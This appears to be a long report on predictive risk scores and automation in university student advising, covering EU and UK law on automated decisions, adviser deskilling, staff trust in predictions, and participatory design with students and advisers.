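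Checking a sample of messages after they are sent takes little work and helps the university estimate how often the whole system makes mistakes. If 20 messages in a sample of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 15%. An error rate in that range would be enough to justify rewriting a template or turning off a faulty rule. The check comes too late for students who have already received a wrong message, so it suits messages that do little harm when they are wrong.

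*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on advice less when they have to decide before seeing it. This is hard to arrange when advisers review a list of flagged students, because being on the list reveals the prediction. A university could mix some unflagged students into the queue and hide the scores until the adviser has made a judgement. About one in 20 of the added students would go on to leave, so the university would also get some idea of what the leavers its system did not flag have in common.

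*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explaining a model's output can increase over-reliance on it, but reduces over-reliance when the output is easy to check compared with doing the task alone. Staff can easily check a reason such as "No logins for 12 days" if it links to the login record, but a list of 15 weighted factors is hard to check and may make a student's score seem more trustworthy than it is.

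A mix of automation and human review is probably best. Software can send deadline reminders by itself, as long as someone checks a sample. An adviser should approve messages that refer to a student's circumstances. Staff making a decision about money or a place on a course should form a view before seeing any score.

### What the law requires

European and British law treat the following two cases very differently. In the first, the chemistry student gets an automatic email inviting him to see an adviser. In the second, the university uses his score of 0.42 to give his place on an oversubscribed laboratory course to someone else, and an administrator clicks to confirm.

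The EU's AI Act lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions or programmes;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive;
- detecting cheating in tests.

Predicting drop-out is not on the list, and the education chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not mention it. The draft treats learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and inform teachers as outside the high-risk category, so a score that only prompts an offer of support is probably outside it too. But the draft counts assigning students to particular courses as high-risk, which would cover the lost place. It also counts automated decisions on scholarship eligibility as high-risk, so using risk scores to award hardship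 grants might be high-risk too.

Adding a reviewer would not take the laboratory course system out of the high-risk category, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some tools with a listed high-risk purpose if they do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals, as a student risk score does. Profiling alone does not make a support tool high-risk if its purpose is not on the list.

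These guidelines are not final. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026.

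Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply a system that lets reviewers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers who know about this bias may still defer to the system, and Article 14 does not set a number of errors they must catch. The provider can build an override button, but the university decides how much time advisers have to use it.

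None of this applies yet to high-risk systems in education. Lawmakers have deferred the main duties for these systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), partly because technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The regulation also softens the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

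Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An invitation to see an adviser is very unlikely to have such effects, but losing a place on a course may well have them, especially if the student needs the course to graduate. The administrator's click would not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22, because official guidance that Green quotes requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

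The Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By analogy, if the university relied heavily on the chemistry student's score, the score might count as the decision even though a person signed the letter. This is less certain if the university calculates the score itself, because in SCHUFA one organisation passed the score to another.

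The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of these rules. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, provided they have safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, and this could matter if a model uses students' ethnicity or health.

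A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", according to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, interprets this to mean that a reviewer must have the discretion to change the decision, not just rubber-stamp it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. On this reading, letting students appeal after they have lost their place is a safeguard, but does not make the original decision a human one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, began consulting on updated guidance in March 2026.

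The table applies the rules to the two cases.

| Rules | The student gets an email | The student loses a place on a course |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if the system is meant for assigning places; oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very unlikely to apply | Likely to apply if the effect is significant and the human check is a formality; SCHUFA may extend it to the score |
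| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Very unlikely to apply, because the effect is not significant | If the effect is significant and nobody was meaningfully involved, the university must explain the decision and let the student contest it |

These rules do little to help a student whom the system wrongly rates as safe. The student gets no email and keeps their place, so they have no obvious decision to contest and may never know that the university scored them.

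## How automation changes advisers' skills and jobs

An adviser can correct the software's mistakes only if she is still good at the work it does for her. Years of using the software could make her worse at that work, a loss of skill that researchers call deskilling. The word covers three processes.

Advisers can lose skills they stop using. An experienced adviser may notice that a student who says everything is fine has stopped mentioning his friends. If she relies for years on software to identify which students to worry about, she may stop listening for such signs.

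New advisers may never learn to check degree requirements themselves. Advisers traditionally learn the rules by checking students' records by hand and having a colleague point out their mistakes. An adviser who has always used software to check schedules may not know the rules well enough to notice when the software is applying last year's version.

Finally, managers can redefine the job so that it no longer requires the skill. If a college judges advisers by how many alerts they close on time, an adviser who is good at long, difficult conversations will spend her time closing alerts instead. She will still have the skill, but the college may hire her successor for speed. One Georgia State adviser used a template for most comments, which could reflect such a job or just a personal habit.

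Practice can restore advisers' faded skills and training can help new staff, but neither will help much if managers reward advisers only for closing tasks.

### Why automation leaves people the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of how automation erodes skill in industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than usual. But after months of watching a screen, even an experienced operator may have lost that skill.

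Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without use. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this experience. The first automated plants could rely on former manual operators, who had learned the process by running it, but later generations of operators would not have that background.

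Chatbots can answer students' questions about deadlines, and software can check their schedules. This leaves advisers with harder cases, such as a student who is failing three courses, owes the university money and wants to change subject. To help that student, an adviser needs to know how the rules on degrees and financial aid interact. Advisers used to practise applying those rules on the easy questions that software can now handle.

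The comparison is limited because Bainbridge wrote about process control and aircraft, whereas advisers still talk to students every day. By her reasoning, advisers' knowledge of degree rules is probably at greater risk than their ability to talk to a worried student, unless alerts come to determine the topic of every meeting.

Bainbridge also doubted that paperwork keeps people alert. Plants often made operators write down readings to hold their attention, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An adviser can choose a closing code just as mechanically. Bainbridge preferred to have operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A college could cheaply give advisers similar practice by having each one plan a few students' schedules every month before looking at the software's version.

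### Who makes the decisions now

Redefining a job can also move decisions to other people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened with student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once knew most of the students they dealt with. They sometimes phoned to ask how a student was doing, or asked the dean about their progress, and they had wide freedom to decide who got a grant and how much.

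In the mid-1960s, the grants office began using computers to store information and print decisions. As the computers took over more of the work, the office had to turn officials' judgements into formal rules. Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, because staff who met the public made the decisions. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still deal with individual cases but mostly fill in fixed electronic forms. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides most cases, and its designers have the real discretion.

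Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers at other Dutch agencies made 77% of decisions on child benefit applications in 2014 and handled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Data analysts had also gained influence by working out which kinds of case to treat as risky.

Someone at a college makes similar choices when setting the threshold for a flag or writing the menu of codes advisers use to close a flag. The person who writes the menu may never meet a student, but if it has no code for "the flag was wrong", advisers can't record that, however sure they are.

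Students can benefit when staff lose discretion. The Dutch officials gave women smaller grants because they could supposedly sew their own clothes, and a department head refused support to a student he saw arriving by car. A formal rule can also be unfair, but outsiders can read it and object.

The Dutch account may also not fit advising well. Zouridis and colleagues make no claims about schools or social work, which advising resembles more than it does issuing tax assessments. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff in automated agencies kept some discretion, but that it became hidden. For example, an adviser who thinks a flag is wrong might select "left voicemail" and move on, so the system's designers would not learn that she had judged the flag to be wrong.

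### What advisers say

The most direct evidence from advising comes from staff opinions. Klempin and colleagues analysed the views of 58 administrators, advisers and other staff at nine American colleges in 2016 and 2017. Thirty-two of them said predictions would help advisers target their support, which was the most common view. One administrator described advisers with 400 to 600 students each who wanted help deciding whom to see first.

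Only six participants raised the concern that the tools were weakening advisers' relationships with students or replacing their judgement. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted each focus group as one participant, and the complaint was common in a group of advisers who already used predictions. One adviser in that group said of the risk ratings, "I don't need that thing to tell me high, low, medium."

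More participants, 15 of the 58, worried about a lack of training. One adviser had seen the dashboard but did not know how to address a risk factor with a student in a meeting. He needed a new skill that nobody had taught him, which is a different problem from losing an old one.

Staff at colleges that already used the tools had more concerns than staff at colleges still planning for them. Using the tools may have exposed real problems, but only three of the colleges already used them, and those three may have differed in other ways.

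None of this evidence measures advisers' skill. The survey by Kyte and colleagues came closer because it followed the same advisers for a year, but it relied on their own accounts. No advising study discussed so far tested the same advisers' unaided judgement before and after they adopted a tool.

### Evidence from endoscopists

Medical researchers have directly measured how using AI affects skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years in practice, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

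*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so the shares should be compared only within a row.

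| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is worrying, but something other than AI may explain it. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

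Detection with AI in the second period was also lower than detection without it in the first. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with busier clinics or different patients having lowered every doctor's results. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which may partly be regression to the mean.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with such long careers could lose a skill in three months. He suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Doctors who are used to relying on AI may look less carefully when it is off.

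The Norwegian results fit this explanation. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection after the AI was removed, and suggest that any harm may be temporary. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the experienced doctors' results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. AI had not improved these doctors' detection while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

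The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the gain did not clearly last. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. They might have been expected to improve over that period, which averaged 17 months, so AI could have slowed their learning. However, other research suggests that detection rates level off after early training. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to tell whether AI had slowed their learning.

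*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Polish result as an early signal that needs testing. Applying it to advisers takes a further inference, because their work is different. Spotting a polyp is a narrow visual task, and a laboratory can quickly check the answer, whereas an adviser may never find out whether she judged a student correctly. Advisers therefore get less of the feedback that helps maintain a skill, but they also have fewer tools that do the whole task for them.

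### Time for conversation and new skills

Supporters of these tools expect them to improve advisers' jobs by taking over routine work, guiding new staff and teaching everyone to use data. EDUCAUSE's *Augmented Intelligence and Ethics of Care in 21st-Century Advising Practice* gives the example of Broward College in Florida, which waited to switch on its software's predictions until its nearly 100 advisers had attended a workshop on the predictions' strengths and limits. One adviser had always kept her door open to students. After the workshop, she checked the grades of those who had visited her that week and realised, "The students that actually need my help were not coming in!" She began phoning students who had failed, nearly failed or withdrawn from a course, and booked four appointments with people who had never seen an adviser.

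The college had not yet switched on the predictions, so the adviser made her useful discovery with an ordinary list of grades. Her example is therefore better evidence for training advisers to look at data than for risk scores. However, the consultant who ran the workshop wrote the article, which reports feedback from one day and does not measure what advisers did later.

Tools can also help new staff do a better job without teaching them to do it alone. AI raised the less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while they were using it. But new staff may learn to aim for a good prediction, as the untrained participants in the LADA study did. A college that wants new advisers to learn could ask them to propose a plan first, then explain any differences between it and the software's suggestion.

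Claims about time saved are mostly estimates, like the University of Hawaiʻi's figure for its chatbots. Advisers also do not automatically get to spend the saved time talking with students. Suppose software saves an adviser with 450 students five hours in a 40-hour week. She could give each student ten more minutes over a 15-week term, or her college could raise her caseload to about 514, leaving no extra time for any student.

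### A study that could settle the question

In a better study, offices would adopt the tool at different times, in random order, and researchers would test advisers at regular intervals without letting them use it. In the schedule below, each group starts using the tool right after a test.

| Offices | First test | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No tool yet | 6 months' use | 12 months' use | 18 months' use |
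| Middle | No tool yet | No tool yet | 6 months' use | 12 months' use |
| Late | No tool yet | No tool yet | No tool yet | 6 months' use |

In each test, advisers would talk to an actor playing a student with an unspoken problem and plan a schedule for a student with a complicated record. The cases would be new each time but equally difficult, and the markers would not know which advisers had been using the tool.

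Suppose the early group's average score falls from 70 to 66 in the first year, while the late group's rises from 70 to 72. The estimated effect of the tool is −6 points, because the early group would presumably have gained two points without it. With 60 advisers in each group and a standard deviation of 12 points in individual changes, the 95% interval would run from about −10 to −2. In practice the interval would be somewhat wider, because advisers in the same office tend to change together.

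To find out whether the tool keeps new staff from learning, researchers would compare recent recruits in offices with and without it after the same number of months in the job. At the end of the study, they could switch the tool off for a month and test everyone again. If scores recovered quickly, that would suggest advisers had only stopped paying attention rather than lost the skill.

Skill tests cannot show whether an adviser's job has changed, because she could score as well as ever and still spend most of her week closing tasks. The researchers should therefore also ask advisers at random moments what they are doing, before and after the tool is introduced, and record what managers measure when they judge advisers' work.

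## Why staff trust, ignore or reject predictions

Many advisers don't use predictions. Trusting a prediction is different from using it, though colleges often attribute low use to a lack of trust. An adviser trusts a risk score if she believes it is usually right, and she uses it if she looks at it or acts on it. Her reliance on it is warranted if she gives it as much weight as its accuracy justifies.

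An adviser may trust a poor model because a vendor's presentation impressed her. Another may distrust a dashboard but open it every morning because her manager checks the logs. A third may ignore a good dashboard because she has no time to learn it. A college that judged enthusiasm by counting logins would wrongly rank the second adviser highest.

### Fourteen advisers who rejected the software

For *Advising the whole student*, Jones (2018) interviewed 14 professional advisers at a public university in an American city. Each advised about 300 students who were trying to qualify for a selective degree programme. Only about a quarter of the university's undergraduates graduated within four years, and part of its state funding depended on results like these, so managers had a strong reason to want new tools.

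They introduced two tools, which Jones calls Degree Tracker and Forecast (both invented names). Degree Tracker set out a fixed plan of courses for each degree. Forecast rated each student's risk of not graduating in their chosen programme as low, moderate or high. None of the 14 advisers used Forecast's predictions strategically.

Some of the advisers' objections were about usability. They could not adjust Degree Tracker's plans to suit a student, and they found some of Forecast's data wrong or missing. Reading a student's transcript and talking with the student was easier.

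They also had moral objections. Most feared that predictions and fixed plans would become self-fulfilling prophecies. Some worried that advisers might neglect high-risk students, who would take the most work, and concentrate on those with better chances.

Finally, the tools conflicted with the advisers' professional values. Nearly all the advisers thought that good advice depends on knowing the "whole student", including the student's job, worries and ambitions, and that students reveal these things only to someone they trust. All of them put the student's interests before the university's. They would recommend a lighter course load to a student who needed one, even though the university wanted students to graduate sooner.

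The interviews show why these advisers rejected Forecast, but not whether they were right to, because Jones did not compare their judgements with the scores. He found some participants by asking others to nominate them, which may have brought in like-minded colleagues, and he accepts that advisers elsewhere might welcome such tools. The worry about neglect also applies without a score, because an adviser with 300 students may give most of her time to those who ask for it.

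### More favourable views

Klempin and colleagues heard a wider range of opinion in their interviews at nine colleges, and views depended heavily on people's jobs:

| Role | Only supportive | Mixed | Only critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Staff introducing the tools | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Advisers and other users | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The two entirely supportive users worked at colleges that were still setting up their software. They had heard presentations about its benefits but had never used it, so they had little evidence for their confidence. At the colleges already using predictions, 14 of 25 participants were entirely critical, compared with 6 of 26 at colleges in the planning stage, although the two groups of colleges may have differed in other ways.

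Staff were more receptive in *Insights of Instructors and Advisors into an Early Prediction Model* (Hershkovitz and Ambrose, 2022), which asked six instructors and advisers about a model that identified first-year students who were not thriving in an orientation course. They broadly welcomed the prediction and its timing. They suggested reasons why students were struggling, mostly to do with motivation and engagement, and proposed adding data on students' backgrounds and learning habits. However, the researchers had invited them to help understand the model, which is more appealing than having to use a finished product. Six people are also too few to show how common their view is.

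At the University of Arizona, most advisers who knew about the new dashboard were neither enthusiastic nor outraged. Kyte and colleagues interviewed 27 advisers. Five used the dashboard, 13 knew about it but did not use it, and nine were unfamiliar with it. In the researchers' earlier survey, 33 of 58 advisers used it, but that figure included anyone who had opened it occasionally. The researchers also chose interviewees with a range of familiarity and advising styles, which may explain part of the gap.

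### Where the 42% figure comes from

In one survey, 42% of instructors used predictive tools and 19% had never heard of them. Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues treat this as evidence of low use in higher education generally. The figures come from *Predictive Learning Analytics and University Teachers* (Herodotou, Maguire and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper on teachers' use of such tools three years after their introduction.

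*Predictive learning analytics*, a notice for a talk by Herodotou at the University of Queensland, describes a survey of 366 teachers in four faculties at the Open University. This is probably the same survey, although the notice says the system had been running for four years. If so, about 154 of the teachers were using the Open University's Early Alert Indicators dashboard and about 70 had never heard of it.

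The figures would then describe one tool at one distance-learning university. They may overstate its use even there, since teachers interested in the dashboard were probably more likely to answer. Low use is also poor evidence of distrust, because the 19% who had never heard of such tools could not have distrusted them.

### What puts staff off

Surprising scores greatly reduce staff's trust in a tool once they start using it. Seventeen people told Klempin and colleagues that they doubted the predictions. All of them worked at colleges already using the predictions, and 15 were advisers or other users. One adviser had seen a high-risk rating for a student with a grade average of 3.9 out of 4, and a low-risk rating for a student with an average of 2.1 who could not pass a course in their major.

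Both ratings could be right. A student with excellent grades may leave because of money, and a student who is failing one subject may switch to another and graduate. The model would be useful to the adviser only if its ratings sometimes surprised him, but he did not know how it weighed its data, so he could not tell whether a surprising rating was an error or a useful warning.

Many advisers have the opposite complaint, that the software shows them what they already know. Of the 18 advisers in the Arizona interviews who knew about the dashboard, 10 said they could get the same information from tools that were easier to use. Thirteen of the 27 advisers preferred reports and spreadsheets they had made or customised themselves.

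Predictions may be more useful to staff who rarely see their students. Herodotou, in *Partnering with educators to take advantage of tools*, describes an Open University engineering student who seemed to be doing well but was at risk of failing because of a pregnancy. A prediction led her tutor to discover the problem and step in. This is one success story from the person who led the tool's evaluation, but a tutor who teaches online could plausibly have missed the problem. Advisers who meet students in person can also overestimate what they know, as the Broward adviser discovered when she checked who had been visiting her office.

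A warning is frustrating if the adviser has nothing to offer the student. More accurate predictions would not have helped the adviser who asked Klempin and colleagues how to address a risk factor with a student in front of him. Forecast's inputs included school results, test scores and past performance, none of which advisers can change. They could suggest a different course load or programme, but Jones's advisers wanted to base these choices on the student's own goals.

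Some advisers also feared that managers would use the software to monitor them. Jones's university had not required advisers to use Forecast in any particular way, but it logged their activity, and an administrator reprimanded those who used it little. Some then logged in and clicked around to look busy. Others expected managers to judge them one day by how quickly their students progressed. Pressure to use the software makes the logs a less reliable guide to whether advisers find the predictions helpful.

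Staff also worry about labelling students. Seven of the people Klempin and colleagues interviewed feared that a risk rating would lead advisers to steer students out of a subject, or lead students to see themselves as failures. Advisers could already steer students based on grades or background, but a score lets them attribute the decision to the software. One Arizona adviser objected to the dashboard treating a change of major as a risk factor, arguing that exploring subjects is part of college.

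One adviser told Jones, "I don't want to have a predetermined notion about a student I've never met." Another argued that a student with a 0.01% chance of success can still succeed. This is true, but a student choosing between two programmes might want to know that only one in ten thousand similar students had succeeded.

Herodotou responds to such fears by arguing that a prediction is most likely to come true when nobody acts on it. This is reasonable when acting means offering help, but it does not address the fear that advisers will expect less of the student. The interviews cannot show how often advisers do so. In Wisconsin, the estimated effect of a high-risk label on graduation was positive, although the data could not rule out a small negative effect.

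Staff may put off learning even a useful tool if they expect it to be replaced. Twenty of the 27 Arizona advisers had learned or been encouraged to adopt new technology that the university soon replaced or withdrew. Suppose a tool takes five hours to learn and saves ten minutes a week over 30 teaching weeks. An adviser would need a full year to recover the time spent learning it, and would save no time overall if the university replaced it by then. Waiting is therefore sensible, but it can become permanent. One adviser said that most colleagues were holding off until the dashboard improved, but Kyte and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had developed a significantly modified version.

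The dashboard also addressed a lack of data, which these advisers did not see as a problem. They never mentioned it when they described the difficulties of their job, but they mentioned university policies 65 times, inconsistency between departments 61 times and caseloads 42 times.

### Training at Broward College

Training could help with some of these problems. Broward College held its compulsory workshop on the ethics of using predictions three months before it planned to switch them on, according to EDUCAUSE. The workshop lasted three and a half hours. Advisers then discussed it for 90 minutes over lunch, and their supervisors stayed for another three and a half hours on leading change.

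The only reported results of the workshop are comments from people who attended. One adviser arrived believing that analytics would replace her judgement and left feeling valued. The consultant who ran the workshop writes that staff were confident about using the new tools. But staff had not yet seen how well the predictions worked for their own students, so their confidence is weak evidence that they would use them well.

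The software was Navigate, an EAB product. The Markup later found that some Navigate models at other universities used race. Broward's advisers would have needed to know whether their own model also used race and how accurate it was for each group of students.

The college could have tested the workshop cheaply by asking advisers, before and after it, to judge the records of former students alongside risk scores, some of them badly wrong. If the training worked, advisers would have rejected more of the wrong scores afterwards without rejecting more of the accurate ones. If the college had measured only how often advisers agreed with the software, those who accepted every score would have done best.

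### Matching reliance to accuracy

None of the interview studies reports how accurate the predictions were for the students concerned. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the sceptical advisers were right to doubt the predictions, and a campaign to raise trust could easily make their decisions worse.

Raising trust can do harm even when a model is fairly good. Suppose an adviser and a model each predict which of 100 students will leave. They agree about 79 students and are both right about 72 of them. They disagree about the other 21:

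| Students they disagree about | Model right | Adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 students she has never met | 7 | 3 |
| 11 students she knows well | 1 | 10 |

In this invented example, the adviser is right about 85 students and the model about 80. If she trusted the model completely, she would make five more mistakes. If she followed it only for students she had never met, she would be right about 89. The model helps most with students she does not know, but Jones's adviser did not want predictions about such students.

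A college could find out where its own model helps by asking advisers to record a quick prediction for a sample of students before seeing the model's scores, then comparing the predictions and scores with what happened. One adviser would provide too few cases for a precise estimate. If the model were right in 8 of the 21 cases where it and the adviser disagreed, its true success rate in such cases could be between about 20% and 60%. If 30 advisers each had the same result, the range would narrow to roughly 34% to 42%.

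Advisers also need error rates from their own college, because a vendor's overall accuracy figure may not hold for part-time students or for a particular department. A useful note beside a flag might read: "Last year we flagged 60 chemistry students by week 4, and 21 left. Of the 340 we did not flag, 12 left." This would show an adviser that most flagged students stay and that some unflagged students leave. The note should also make clear that the numbers are small, so the true leaving rate among flagged students could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

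Knowing what happened to individual students would help advisers learn from these figures. At the end of each term, the software could show each adviser which students they had worried about, which the model had flagged, and which of these had left. It should also show who received help, because the flag may still have been right if a student stayed after a phone call.

Telling staff when a model is likely to be wrong may also help. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) examines cases in which a student-success model is confident but mistaken. In its survey, 82% of participants agreed that information about such cases made them feel more assisted, and 61% felt they could use predictions more successfully. They still relied less on the model than on a person's recommendation, which is sensible if the person is right more often. However, about a fifth of participants had never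 taught, and the percentages reflect participants' opinions rather than the quality of their decisions. Advisers' concerns about AdvisingWise also eased after a short demonstration, although it did not test the system's accuracy with real students.

The best time to measure accuracy is before staff see any scores. A college can run the model privately for a term or a year, depending on the outcome it predicts, and compare the scores with what happens. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot affect the results. Jones's university was almost in this position by accident, because its advisers ignored Forecast's predictions. It could have compared those predictions with which students graduated to find out whether the advisers were missing anything.

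## Designing the system with advisers and students

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it share in the decisions about it. In student support, they are mainly advisers, teaching staff and students. At the university that Jones studied, managers introduced Forecast and then reprimanded advisers who rarely used it.

Participatory design comes from Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices and trade unions feared that their members would lose skills and control over their work. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help local branches study planned systems and decide what they wanted from them. This work led to agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a say in how they were introduced. Similar projects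 followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the 1980s, a project called UTOPIA had newspaper workers try out page layout on cardboard mock-ups of equipment, so they could criticise a design without knowing how to program.

Those workers had unions that could bargain with the employer. Students and advisers often have much less bargaining power, so a university can easily copy the mock-ups and workshops without giving participants the same influence.

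Suppose a university plans to flag every student with a risk score above 0.35. It could involve advisers and students in three ways:

- In a consultation, managers present the plan, collect comments and make the decision themselves.
- In co-design, participants work on the plan with the developers, for example by sketching the adviser's screen, but managers can still reject the result.
- With shared decision power, the university cannot go ahead unless participants agree or a panel on which they have votes approves the plan.

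A workshop can look the same in all three cases, so participants should ask at the start who has the final say.

### The Sydney forum

In 2021, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) asked a group of students and teaching staff what principles should govern its use of analytics and AI in teaching. Buckingham Shum (2022), who coordinated the process, describes it in *The UTS “EdTech Ethics” Deliberative Democracy Consultation*. The process used deliberative democracy, in which a small group chosen to resemble a larger population learns about a subject, questions experts and works towards a shared recommendation.

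The organisers chose 20 of 131 applicants, balancing gender, discipline and stage of study as far as they could. The group had 11 students, five academics and four casual tutors, but no places for professional advisers. It met online five times over seven weeks with an outside facilitator. UTS paid the students and casual tutors for 17 hours each.

Every principle in the final draft had the support of at least 80% of the group. Some of the examples attached to the principles would have given staff and students a majority of the votes on any panel buying a new system, and "not procuring" would always have been an option. Students would have opted in to each system rather than out. UTS would also have removed any system that kept attracting large numbers of complaints or harming students or staff.

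UTS (2023) reports that the university has since adopted principles from the forum in its AI policy. The five principles in the policy's ethics template cover community benefit, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, but not opting in or a majority vote on purchases.

In May 2023, UTS asked 20 other students to review its plans for predictive models. One model would identify new students likely to leave before the census date, when they become liable for fees. The students asked to be able to consent or decline, and staff replied that the university would have to check whether opting out was technically possible. UTS seems to have found it easier to adopt general principles than proposals that would limit what it could do.

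The students gained some influence. The Students' Association has a seat on the board that oversees AI at UTS, and UTS says the reports from its 2023 workshops have shaped its policy. But neither the 2022 nor the 2023 report identifies a system that the university changed or dropped because of what participants said.

### Decisions that participants can change

Developers make many choices that depend on values or on knowledge of advising. *Lost in Translation* (2022), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, examines these choices through interviews with 15 education researchers and practitioners. Liu's team collected 20 papers that applied machine learning to education and discussed one with each interviewee, covering nine in all. Every interviewee raised problems outside the technical work, either in how researchers had turned an educational goal into a prediction task or in how the prediction would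 be used to help students.

The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and the papers mainly from technical conferences, so the counts do not show how common these problems are in systems that colleges use. The interviews are more useful for showing which decisions advisers and students could question.

**What the model predicts.** Ten interviewees criticised the papers for relying on a single measure, such as graduating on time. One suggested also considering whether students graduate satisfied or know what they want to do next. Such outcomes are hard to measure, but participants could still replace a target that is easy to measure but unhelpful. Advisers might prefer a model that predicts which students will miss the next assignment, because they can act on that within days. EDUCAUSE's *A Framework for Student Success Analytics* advises colleges to consider how changing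 one outcome, such as pass rates, may affect others, such as withdrawals.

One interviewee described a state agency that left race out of its model because the small gain in accuracy was not worth the likely objections. The UTS students saw less risk of bias in a model that used their activity in university systems but no demographic data. But they suggested that Indigenous students might like to hear from Jumbunna, the university's Indigenous centre, and staff would need demographic data to arrange this. One solution would be to keep demographic data out of the model and use it only to decide who contacts each student.

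The experts at the workshop warned that letting students withdraw their data could bias the model, because some kinds of student might opt out more than others. A university could instead keep all students' data in the model but let them refuse contact. This would protect accuracy, but it would not satisfy a student who objects to the tracking itself.

**Setting thresholds.** One interviewee pointed out that a pass mark groups students who just miss it with those who are struggling badly. Advisers could ask for two risk thresholds, a lower one for emails and a higher one for calls.

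Twelve interviewees discussed the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. One warned that a risk tool could become an "unfunded mandate" for teachers, who would have to act on its predictions without extra time or money. Another thought telling a student that staff were worried about repeated absences would be better than giving a percentile. At Indiana, Downey and colleagues found that unmet financial need and difficult course schedules were among their model's strongest predictors. They argue that these findings are reasons to offer financial help earlier and to examine how departments design and sequence courses. Advisers cannot make these changes alone, so the design group also needs people from the finance office and academic departments.

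Many UTS students said an unexpected call, text or email would be stressful. They suggested sending an email the day before a call, so that students would be more likely to answer. This is sensible, but a few students at Sheffield Hallam said a text announcing a call had made them anxious, so a university should test the message before sending it to everyone.

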